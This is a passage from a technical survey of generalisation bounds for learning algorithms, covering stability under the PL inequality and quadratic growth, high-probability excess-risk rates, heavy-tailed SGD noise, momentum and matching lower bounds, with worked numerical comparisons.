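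The simplest case is hᵢ = ε sᵢ Σ_{j≠i} sⱼ with random signs s₁, …, sₙ. The sum of all the hᵢ has about n² terms of size ε, but their signs are mixed, so it is only about nε. Dividing by n gives about ε, whereas McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound of order ε√n. The main theorem extends this to every such family of functions. For p ≥ 2, the pth root of the mean pth power of |Σᵢ hᵢ| is at most 30pnε, and taking p = log(e²/δ) gives the high-probability bound. Under the same assumptions, the 2020 theorem had a factor of 12√2·⌈log₂ n⌉, which is about 339 for a million examples, in place of a constant 15.

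No proof can improve the order of this bound from uniform stability alone. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen construct a stable algorithm whose gap is at least

(1/256) min{M, εp + M√(p/n)}

with probability at least e^(−p), for every p ≥ 1.

SGD adds a second source of randomness, the choice of indices. Feldman and Vondrák show that, for most standard ways of picking batches, the stability of SGD stays close to its average over the indices. Requiring a bound to hold with high probability over both the data and the indices therefore worsens it by at most a logarithmic factor.

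### High-probability excess risk of order 1/n

The sampling error M/√n would dominate any 1/n rate, but it largely cancels in the excess risk. When the training loss of A(S) is below its population risk, the same is usually true of the best model w⋆. The remaining error comes from the noise in the difference between their losses, which shrinks as A(S) approaches w⋆.

To use this, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy assumed in 2021 that every w has a minimiser u of the population risk for which the variance of f(w; z) − f(u; z) is at most B times the excess risk of w. If the losses are G-Lipschitz and F has quadratic growth with constant μ, this holds with B = 2G²/μ. The variance is at most G²‖w − u‖², and quadratic growth bounds ‖w − u‖² by 2/μ times the excess risk. For an exact empirical minimiser with stability ε, the bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen is then of order

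(ε + (M + B)/n) log(1/δ),

without the log n that Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy had next to ε.

A second result drops both the assumption on F and the stability of the minimiser. Suppose the losses are G-Lipschitz and F_S has quadratic growth with constant μ for every S. With probability at least 1 − δ, every algorithm's output satisfies

F(A(S)) − min F ≤ 1310 G² log(e²/δ)/(μn) + G√(2·(optimisation error)/μ).

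The proof works with the minimum value of F_S, which does not depend on which minimiser the algorithm picks. Let u minimise F_S, and let S′ be S with zᵢ replaced by a fresh z. Then f(u; z) − f(u; zᵢ) is n times F_S′(u) − F_S(u). As noted earlier, F_S′(u) is at most 8G²/(μn²) above the minimum of F_S′, so

f(u; z) − f(u; zᵢ) ≤ n[min F_S′ − min F_S] + 8G²/(μn).

Averaging over z and i turns the left-hand side into F(u) − min F_S. The right-hand side no longer contains u, and the concentration theorem bounds how much the minimum value varies with the data.

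The constant 1310 is large. For G = 1, μ = 0.01, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the logarithmic bound for an exact minimiser is 0.87. Applying Markov's inequality to the average bound 2G²/(μn) gives 0.02. The logarithmic bound is smaller only when δ is below about 1 in 7,000.

### Stability of gradients

The square in the PL inequality offers a way past 1/n. If the population risk satisfies it with constant μ, then

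F(w) − min F ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2μ),

so a population gradient of order 1/n gives an excess risk of order 1/n². Training makes the empirical gradient small, and the question is how far the two gradients differ.

The stability of gradients, mentioned earlier, helps to control this difference. Lei introduced it in 2023. An algorithm has gradient stability ε_g if, for all S and S′ that differ in one example and every z,

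‖∇f(A(S); z) − ∇f(A(S′); z)‖ ≤ ε_g.

For L-smooth losses, the gradient stability ε_g is at most L times the distance between the two trained models. For strongly convex losses, the minimisers are at most 2G/(μn) apart, so ε_g ≤ 2GL/(μn). The same bound holds for gradient descent with step size 1/L after any number of steps. For smooth non-convex losses in general, *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)* (Zhu, Li and Liu, 2024) cites a gradient stability of order T/n, which is useless once the number of steps T exceeds n.

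Fan and Lei proved in 2024 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the two gradients satisfies

‖∇F(A(S)) − ∇F_S(A(S))‖ ≲ ε_g log(n) log(1/δ) + G√(log(1/δ)/n).

The second term is of order G/√n, and squaring it gives 1/n again. Zhu and colleagues replaced G in this term by the root mean square of ‖∇f(A(S); z)‖ over new examples z, and added a term of order G log(1/δ)/n. Near a good solution most gradients are much smaller than G. In the bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen the log n disappears, and the variance of the gradients replaces their mean square:

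‖∇F(A(S)) − ∇F_S(A(S))‖ ≤ 84ε_g log(e²/δ) + 2√(V_g log(e²/δ)/n) + 4G log(e²/δ)/n,

where V_g is the variance of ∇f(A(S); z) over new examples.

### The excess-risk bound, term by term

Four steps lead from this inequality to the excess risk.

1. The PL inequality bounds √(2μ(F(A(S)) − min F)) by ‖∇F(A(S))‖.
2. The triangle inequality splits that norm into the empirical gradient and the gap between the gradients.
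3. One assumes that the gradient variance is at most v₀ + v₁ times the excess risk. For non-negative L-smooth losses this holds with v₀ = 2L·min F and v₁ = 2L.
4. One squares both sides. The excess risk now also appears on the right, and for n ≥ 8v₁ log(e²/δ)/μ one can move it to the left.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is then at most the sum of four terms. The last column assumes an exact minimiser of strongly convex losses with G = L = 1, μ = 0.01, min F = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a million examples.

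| Term | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (4/μ)‖∇F_S(A(S))‖² | training stopped early | 0 |
| 8v₀ log(e²/δ)/(μn) | gradient noise at the best model | 0.0005 |
| 128G² log²(e²/δ)/(μn²) | rare large gradients | 0.0000006 |
| 56,448 ε_g² log²(e²/δ)/μ | influence of single examples on the model | 9.9 |

The stability term decreases as 1/n², but it dominates because ε_g²/μ equals 4G²L²/(μ³n²), which has a large constant. Reducing the stability term to 0.01 takes about 31 million examples, and by then the noise term is below 0.00002.

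Zhu and colleagues' version has the same four terms up to constants, with min F in the second and an extra factor of log² n in the fourth. It also requires n ≥ 16κ² log(6/δ), whereas the newer condition is n ≥ 16κ log(e²/δ). For κ = 100 and δ = 0.01, these require about a million and 10,600 examples, respectively.

Zhu and colleagues apply their bound to three algorithms for strongly convex, smooth and Lipschitz losses. If min F is of order 1/n, the excess risk is of order 1/n², up to logarithms, for the exact minimiser, for projected gradient descent after about log n steps, and for SGD after about n² steps. Zhang, Yang and Jin proved this rate for the exact minimiser in 2017, but their proof requires a number of examples proportional to the dimension. A later version of Zhu and colleagues' paper replaces strong convexity with the PL inequality for the exact minimiser. The earlier counterexamples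 with the helix of minimisers and with the 2n indices refute that result, because PL alone does not make the gradients stable.

### When the rate is 1/n² and when it cannot be

The four terms are all of order 1/n² if v₀, ε_g and the empirical gradient norm are of order 1/n. An algorithm can make ε_g and the empirical gradient norm this small, but v₀ is determined by the data.

Estimating a mean shows that v₀ cannot be ignored. Let z be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the loss be ½(w − z)². The gradient variance is 1 at every w, so v₀ does not shrink. The sample mean z̄ minimises the empirical risk, so the empirical gradient there is zero, and its gradient stability is 2/n. Its excess risk is z̄²/2, which averages 1/(2n). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that this excess risk is at least 1/(4n) with probability at least 1/12. So no bound of order 1/n² can hold for all smooth, strongly convex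 problems.

The helix example has the fast rate if the noise falls as n grows. Each data point is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise, and every empirical minimiser has an excess risk of ½(z̄ − ρ)², which averages ρ(1 − ρ)/(2n). With ρ = 1/n this is about 1/(2n²), but the data distribution then changes with n. For a fixed distribution, v₀ is constant, and the second term is of order 1/n unless v₀ is zero.

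Lei and Ying's bound in expectation, of order L·min F/(μn), already had this property. The later work adds a guarantee for individual training sets.

### PL on the empirical risk alone

The results on gradient stability need a PL inequality for the population risk and a separate proof that ε_g is small. Under PL without strong convexity, such a proof may not exist. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen therefore also prove bounds that need neither. They assume the following:

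- The parameter w ranges over the whole space, which may have infinitely many dimensions.
- Every single-example loss is non-negative, continuously differentiable and L-smooth.
- The population risk has a minimiser w⋆, and ‖∇f(w⋆; z)‖ ≤ G⋆ for every z. Gradients elsewhere can be of any size.
- F_S satisfies the PL inequality with the same μ for almost every training set S.
- n ≥ 4κ.

Let v⋆ be the variance of ∇f(w⋆; z). With probability at least 1 − δ, every minimiser ŵ of F_S satisfies

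F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) ≤ 14L v⋆ log(6/δ)/(μ²n) + 10L G⋆² log²(6/δ)/(μ²n²).

The proof uses the comparison of minimisers described earlier, not the new theorem for stable algorithms. It starts from a minimiser within about ‖∇F_S(w⋆)‖/μ of w⋆. The mean squared norm of this gradient is v⋆/n, so by smoothness the minimiser has an average excess risk of at most about L v⋆/(2μ²n), which is the main part of the first term.

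For gradient descent with step size 1/L from a starting point w₀ that does not depend on the data, the bound is

28L v⋆ log(6/δ)/(μ²n) + 20L G⋆² log²(6/δ)/(μ²n²) + 2κ(1 − 1/κ)^T (F_S(w₀) − min F_S).

The bound does not increase with T and holds for all T ≥ 1 simultaneously, so one can look at the training run before choosing when to stop.

A third result covers bounded convex parameter sets, with the PL inequality in its corrected form for boundaries. It also assumes ‖∇f(w; z)‖² ≤ 2Lf(w; z) on the set and f(w⋆; z) ≤ B. Every minimiser then has an excess risk of at most

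264κ² (min F·log(3/δ)/n + B log²(3/δ)/n²).

These bounds have an extra factor of κ compared with Lei and Ying's. In the example with L = 1, μ = 0.01, min F = 0.05 and a million training examples, v⋆ is at most 2L·min F = 0.1, and the bound for an exact minimiser is 0.09 at δ = 0.01. Lei and Ying's average bound is 0.00008, which gives 0.008 at the same δ by Markov's inequality. The newer bound is smaller here only for δ below about 1 in 1,600. It can be smaller at larger δ when v⋆ is far below 2L·min F, for instance if the loss includes a constant that no model can remove.

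Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that assuming the PL inequality on almost every training set is restrictive, because it forces the loss on almost every single example to satisfy the inequality with the same μ. Otherwise, with positive probability, the losses on all n examples would violate the inequality at the same w, and so would their average.

It also rules out ordinary least squares with two or more features whose inputs have a continuous distribution. With positive probability, all n inputs lie very close to one non-zero vector x₀ without all being parallel. The second eigenvalue of the Hessian is then positive but at most the largest ‖xᵢ − x₀‖², which can be arbitrarily small. So no single μ > 0 works for almost every training set. Adding a quadratic penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² restores the assumption, with μ at least λ.

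If v⋆ is zero, every example has zero gradient at w⋆, so each loss has its minimum there. G⋆ can then also be zero, and the theorem gives zero excess risk for every minimiser. For a fixed distribution, the bound for an exact minimiser is therefore either of order 1/n or zero.

### SGD with heavy-tailed noise

High-probability results for SGD depend on how often the gradient noise, the difference between the gradient on the drawn example and the full gradient, is very large. Measurements on neural networks have suggested that large values are more common than a Gaussian distribution would allow. Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, assume that, given the history of the run, the noise at each step satisfies

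E exp[(log(‖noise‖/K + 1))^β] ≤ 2

for fixed K and β > 1. A smaller β allows heavier tails. The probability of noise larger than t falls faster than any power of t but may fall more slowly than exp(−t^c) for every c > 0. Lognormal noise satisfies the condition for every β below 2.

At any given w, the noise from a finite training set is bounded. The real content of the assumption is that one K serves for every step. The theorem for PL objectives further assumes the following:

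- The single-example losses are L-smooth, with bounded gradients at the starting point.
- The initial optimisation error is bounded.
- The product ηₜ‖∇F_S(wₜ)‖ stays bounded throughout the run.
- F_S satisfies the PL inequality on the whole space with constant μ₀ for every S, and F satisfies it with constant μ. Neither constant depends on n or the number of parameters d.

The step sizes are 4/(μ₀(t + t₀)), where t₀ is at least 8L/μ₀ and at least 1. Let Q = exp(2(log(T/δ))^(1/β)) be the price of the heavy tails. After T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, the optimisation error of the last iterate is of order

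Q√(log T·log(e/δ))/T.

The squared distance between the population and empirical gradients is at most of order

Q(d + log(1/δ)) log(e/δ) log T/n

at every iterate. The PL inequality for F converts the sum of the two into a bound on the excess risk. For T of order n, the second dominates, and the excess risk is of order d/n, up to Q and logarithms.

Tong and colleagues bound the difference between the empirical and population gradients at every point of a ball that contains the whole path of SGD, instead of using stability. The step sizes add up to about (4/μ₀) log T, so the ball has to grow with T, and the generalisation term grows with it. Covering the ball also makes the bound depend on the dimension d. Running SGD for much longer than n steps therefore makes the bound worse, although the theorem does not show that the population risk itself rises.

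The factor Q grows more slowly than any power of n, but it is large for realistic values of n and T. When T = n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, Q is about 5,300 for β = 2 and about 1.1 million for β = 1.5. With β = 2 and d = 1,000 parameters, Q·d/n alone is above 5.

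## How the rates compare with the convex ones

The PL inequality, quadratic growth and the strict-saddle property are weaker assumptions than strong convexity but stronger than smoothness alone. The table compares the main bounds for L-smooth losses.

In the table, D is the distance from the starting point to a minimiser, m is the average minimum of the empirical risk, and v⋆ is the variance of the gradients at the best model. The last column gives the number of single-example gradients that is enough to bring the excess risk down to the order of the bound, for L = 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms. In the strict-saddle row, ε₀ is the smaller of τ and γ²/H, where H bounds how fast the Hessian changes.

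| Objective and source | Bound | Assumptions beyond smoothness | Guarantee | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (Hardt and colleagues) | order GD/√n, excess risk | Lipschitz | expectation | n, SGD |
| Strongly convex (Hardt and colleagues) | 2G²/(μn), uniform stability | Lipschitz on a bounded set | expectation | n/μ, SGD |
| PL (Charles and Papailiopoulos) | 2G²/(μn), uniform stability | Lipschitz, matching minimisers | expectation | n²/μ, SGD |
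| PL (Lei and Ying) | 16Lm/(μn), excess risk | n ≥ 4κ | expectation | n/μ², SGD |
| PL (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen) | order Lv⋆ log(1/δ)/(μ²n), excess risk | n ≥ 4κ, bounded gradients at the best model | high probability | n/μ, gradient descent |
| Quadratic growth (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen) | 1310G² log(e²/δ)/(μn), excess risk | Lipschitz | high probability | no general count |
| Strict saddle (Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz) | 2G²/(αn), average stability | Lipschitz, equally deep minima, n > max(G/τ, L/γ) | expectation | n/ε₀² + n/α, perturbed gradient descent |
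| General non-convex (Hardt and colleagues) | order T^(Lc/(1+Lc))/n, uniform stability | Lipschitz, loss between 0 and 1, steps of at most c/t | expectation | no general count |

Two rows have no count because gradient descent can stop at a point with a high loss, and no number of further steps helps.

### What PL keeps and what it gives up

The PL inequality and strong convexity give bounds of the same order, 1/(μn). For exact minimisers of Lipschitz losses, the uniform stability is at most 2G²/(μn) under strong convexity and 4G²/(μn) under PL without the matching assumption. For smooth losses, the constant is smaller under PL. Lei and Ying's own bound under PL is 16Lm/(μn), and they cite a textbook bound of 48Lm/(μn) for the minimiser of a strongly convex empirical risk.

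The known high-probability bounds for the PL and strongly convex cases are further apart. For a strongly convex population risk, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen cite a 2017 result of order κ·min F/n plus a term of order 1/(μn²). Their bound under PL can be of order κ²·min F/n, because v⋆ can be as large as 2L·min F. However, the 2017 result needs a number of examples proportional to the dimension, while theirs does not.

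A strongly convex risk has one minimiser, whereas the minimisers of a PL risk can have nearly equal losses and very different parameters, as in the helix example. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions, but anyone who interprets the fitted parameters loses a guarantee that strong convexity provides.

Uniform stability under PL also requires the same μ on neighbouring training sets and a zero gradient at the minimisers. Strong convexity gives the bound even when the minimiser lies on the boundary of a bounded set.

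The PL condition also doesn't guarantee contraction. On a strongly convex loss, the bound 2G²/(μn) holds for SGD after any number of steps. On a PL loss, two runs can move apart as they descend, so the bound applies only once both are close to a minimum. This is why the result in the third row of the table requires so many gradients.

### Acceleration and momentum

The PL condition also does not guarantee Nesterov acceleration, which replaces κ by √κ in the number of steps for a strongly convex function. For κ = 10,000 and a hundredfold reduction in the error, that is about 460 steps instead of 46,000, ignoring constants. Yue and colleagues proved that no method that uses only gradients can achieve this speedup on every PL function.

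Their hard function links its parameters in a chain. Each parameter also has its own term, whose slope is zero at the starting point, so the parameter does not move until its neighbour has moved. Each gradient can therefore move only one new parameter. The chain consists of blocks whose length is proportional to κ. Each block contributes less to the loss than the one before it by a constant factor, so reaching an error of ε requires passing through about log(1/ε) blocks.

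A comparable convex quadratic chain, without the non-convex terms, has a condition number κ that grows like the square of its length, so moving along it takes about √κ gradient evaluations, which is the accelerated rate. With the non-convex terms, κ grows only in proportion to the length, so moving along the chain takes about κ gradient evaluations. The function has more parameters than the method takes steps, so the result does not exclude faster methods for problems with few parameters.

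Extra conditions can restore the faster rate, as in two 2026 results that Karimi and colleagues list. Hermant adds a condition on the direction of the gradient, and Feng and Yuan prove acceleration close to a solution for twice continuously differentiable functions. Karimi and colleagues recall that in 2016 they expected PL to replace strong convexity in the proof for every algorithm.

Faster convergence does not always mean better stability during optimisation. In 2018, Chen, Jin and Yu showed that, for quadratic losses, the uniform stability of full-gradient Nesterov momentum after t steps is at most of order t²/n, and they conjectured the same for all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren refuted the conjecture with a convex, Lipschitz and smooth problem on which the method's instability grows exponentially with t.

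The stochastic version is more stable on average. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (May 2026) covers both Polyak's and Nesterov's momentum for smooth convex losses, with any fixed momentum weight β below 1. It bounds the average squared distance between two models whose training sets differ in one example. The bound on the distance is larger than that for plain SGD at the same step size by a factor of at most order (1 − β)^(−3/2), which is about 32 for β = 0.9.

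Much of this factor arises because momentum lengthens the steps. Polyak's momentum with step size η moves the parameters about as far as plain SGD with step size η/(1 − β). At equal effective step sizes, the two bounds differ only in a term that does not grow with the number of passes. For β = 0.9, this term stops dominating after about 70 passes.

The excess risk is of order √((min F)/n) if min F is at least 1/n, and of order 1/n otherwise. The theorem requires at least on the order of n/(1 − β) steps, or about ten passes over the data for β = 0.9, whereas plain SGD reaches the 1/√n rate in one pass. Momentum therefore keeps the convex rate, but these bounds do not show that it improves on plain SGD.

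On a PL objective, the bounds for any convergent algorithm already cover momentum.

### When 1/(μn) is better than 1/√n

The convex rate does not contain μ. With G = D = 1 and no constant in the convex bound, 2/(μn) is smaller than 1/√n only if

μ > 2/√n,

which is 0.002 for a million examples. Solving for n gives n > 4/μ².

| μ | Examples needed before 2/(μn) is below 1/√n |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 |
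| 0.01 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 4 million |
| 0.0001 | 400 million |

For small μ, this is a much stronger requirement than n ≥ 4κ, which needs only 4/μ examples when L = 1.

The training horizon ηT, the step size times the number of steps, explains the threshold. For convex losses, the influence of one example grows in proportion to ηT, and ηT ≈ √n best balances this growth against the optimisation error. Strong convexity stops the growth once ηT reaches about 1/μ. If 1/μ is much larger than √n, it is best to stop training before the curvature has much effect.

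For smooth losses, the threshold on μ depends on the noise, min F. With L = 1 and no constant in the convex rate, 16L·min F/(μn) is smaller than the convex rate √(min F/n) when μ > 16√(min F/n). For min F = 0.05 and a million examples, the threshold is 0.0036.

The comparison applies directly only to objectives that are both convex and PL, such as least squares. The convex 1/√n rate does not apply to non-convex PL objectives. The fallback for those is to stop SGD early, which gives the bound G√(2L)/(μ√n), also with μ in the denominator.

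For convex losses, the quadratic penalty described earlier compensates for a small μ. With G = 1, a best w of length at most 1 and a million examples, the penalty's weight is 0.002, the same as the threshold.

Adding a penalty to a non-convex PL function can create a local minimum that is not global. For example, every stationary point of the loss (w − 10)² + 3sin²(w − 10) is a global minimum. Adding the penalty 0.1w² creates a local minimum near w = 7.8, where the penalised loss is about 12.9, compared with 9.8 at the global minimum near w = 9.7. Gradient descent from w = 0 with small steps converges to the local minimum near 7.8.

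### Realistic values of μ

The eigenvalue ratio that Lei and Ying measured on IJCNN, about 0.001 for large subsets, gives a rough estimate of μ on real data. For a subset of 50,000 examples, this ratio means that the largest eigenvalue is 50 times the smallest. If the inputs are scaled so that the largest is 1, the smallest is 0.02. This is above the threshold 2/√n, which is 0.009, so the fast rate is better by a factor of about two.

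This is a favourable case, with few features and many examples. The variance of the data often drops quickly from one direction to the next. If the jth eigenvalue is 1/j², then μ is 1/d² for d features, and with a million examples μ is above the threshold only when d is at most 22. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* describes the strong convexity constant as extremely small in many practical settings, and notes that theory often suggests choosing it near 1/√n. When μ = 1/√n, 1/(μn) equals 1/√n.

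Network models have much lower values of μ. The deep linear network described earlier, with ten layers, 100 inputs and smallest singular values of 0.5, has μ of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so its threshold is about 3 × 10¹³ examples. For models that can fit any labels, more data does not help, because μ is at most L/n, which is below 2/√n once n exceeds L²/4.

### What no analysis can improve

For convex losses, the growth of the bound with training time is real. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, show that for any number of steps there is a smooth convex problem on which the expected excess risk of gradient descent is at least of order

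1/(ηT) + ηT/n.

In the convex case, the excess risk of both gradient descent and SGD has a lower bound of order 1/(ηT) + ηT/n. The first term is optimisation error and the second is overfitting. Both match the upper bounds of Hardt and colleagues, and their sum is smallest, of order 1/√n, at ηT = √n. With a million examples, that is ηT = 1,000. Training 100 times longer at the same step size raises the lower bound from order 0.001 to order 0.1.

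Earlier lower bounds in *Stability of SGD* (2021) were on stability. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an unstable algorithm need not have a large excess risk, so a lower bound on excess risk needed a separate proof. Their proof uses the fact that n random gradients rarely cancel exactly. At the best model, the average gradient typically has size 1/√n, so each step moves w a distance of order η/√n away from it.

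A one-parameter loss shows how this fits with the strongly convex rate. Let

f(w; z) = (μ/2)w² − zw,

where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The best model is w = 0. If gradient descent starts there, its expected excess risk after T steps is

(1 − (1 − ημ)^T)²/(2μn).

At ηT = 1/μ this is about 0.2·ηT/n, which is the overfitting term of Zhang and colleagues. With further training it levels off at 1/(2μn). The worst loss for a given training time therefore has curvature of about 1/(ηT), which shrinks as training gets longer.

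The same example gives a lower bound for PL objectives, because every strongly convex function satisfies the PL inequality with the same μ. The gradients have length at most 2 for |w| ≤ 1/μ, so G = 2 and the upper bound 2G²/(μn) is 8/(μn), 16 times the true value. A theorem that assumes only PL, smoothness and Lipschitz losses can improve the constant for exact minimisers, but not the order.

The factor κ in Lei and Ying's bound is also necessary. Suppose a feature x equals 1 in a fraction p of the examples and 0 in the rest. The label y is s or −s with equal probability when x is 1, and y is 0 when x is 0. The squared loss ½(wx − y)² has L = 1, the average loss has curvature p, and the smallest population risk is min F = ps²/2. The minimiser of the empirical risk is the mean of about pn labels, so its expected excess risk is about s²/(2n) when pn is large. With μ = p, this excess risk equals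 L·min F/(μn), which is one sixteenth of Lei and Ying's upper bound. Here κ = 1/p, so κ is large when the feature is rare and few examples contain information about its weight.

The statistical lower bounds for PL in these examples come from strongly convex problems. The result of Yue and colleagues is specific to PL, but it concerns the number of gradients, not the number of examples. In the boundary example of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, an exact minimiser keeps an excess risk of at least ½. This separates PL from strong convexity, which with the same constants would force the excess risk to fall like 1/n.

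For strict-saddle problems, the earlier PCA examples show that the rate 1/(gn) has the right dependence on n and the eigengap g, and that part of the theorem's requirement on n is unavoidable.

The rates are less settled for convex problems in which one model minimises the loss on every example. The upper bound for gradient descent is of order 1/(ηT) + 1/n + ηT/n². Zhang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound as long as ηT is at most of order n, so the best rate is 1/n. For longer training, their lower bound is only 1/(ηT) + 1/n. At ηT = n² the upper bound no longer guarantees anything, while the lower bound is still of order 1/n. They conjecture that the upper bound is loose and support this with analyses of one-dimensional convex problems and linear regression. If they are right, long training would do no harm in such problems even when μ is zero.
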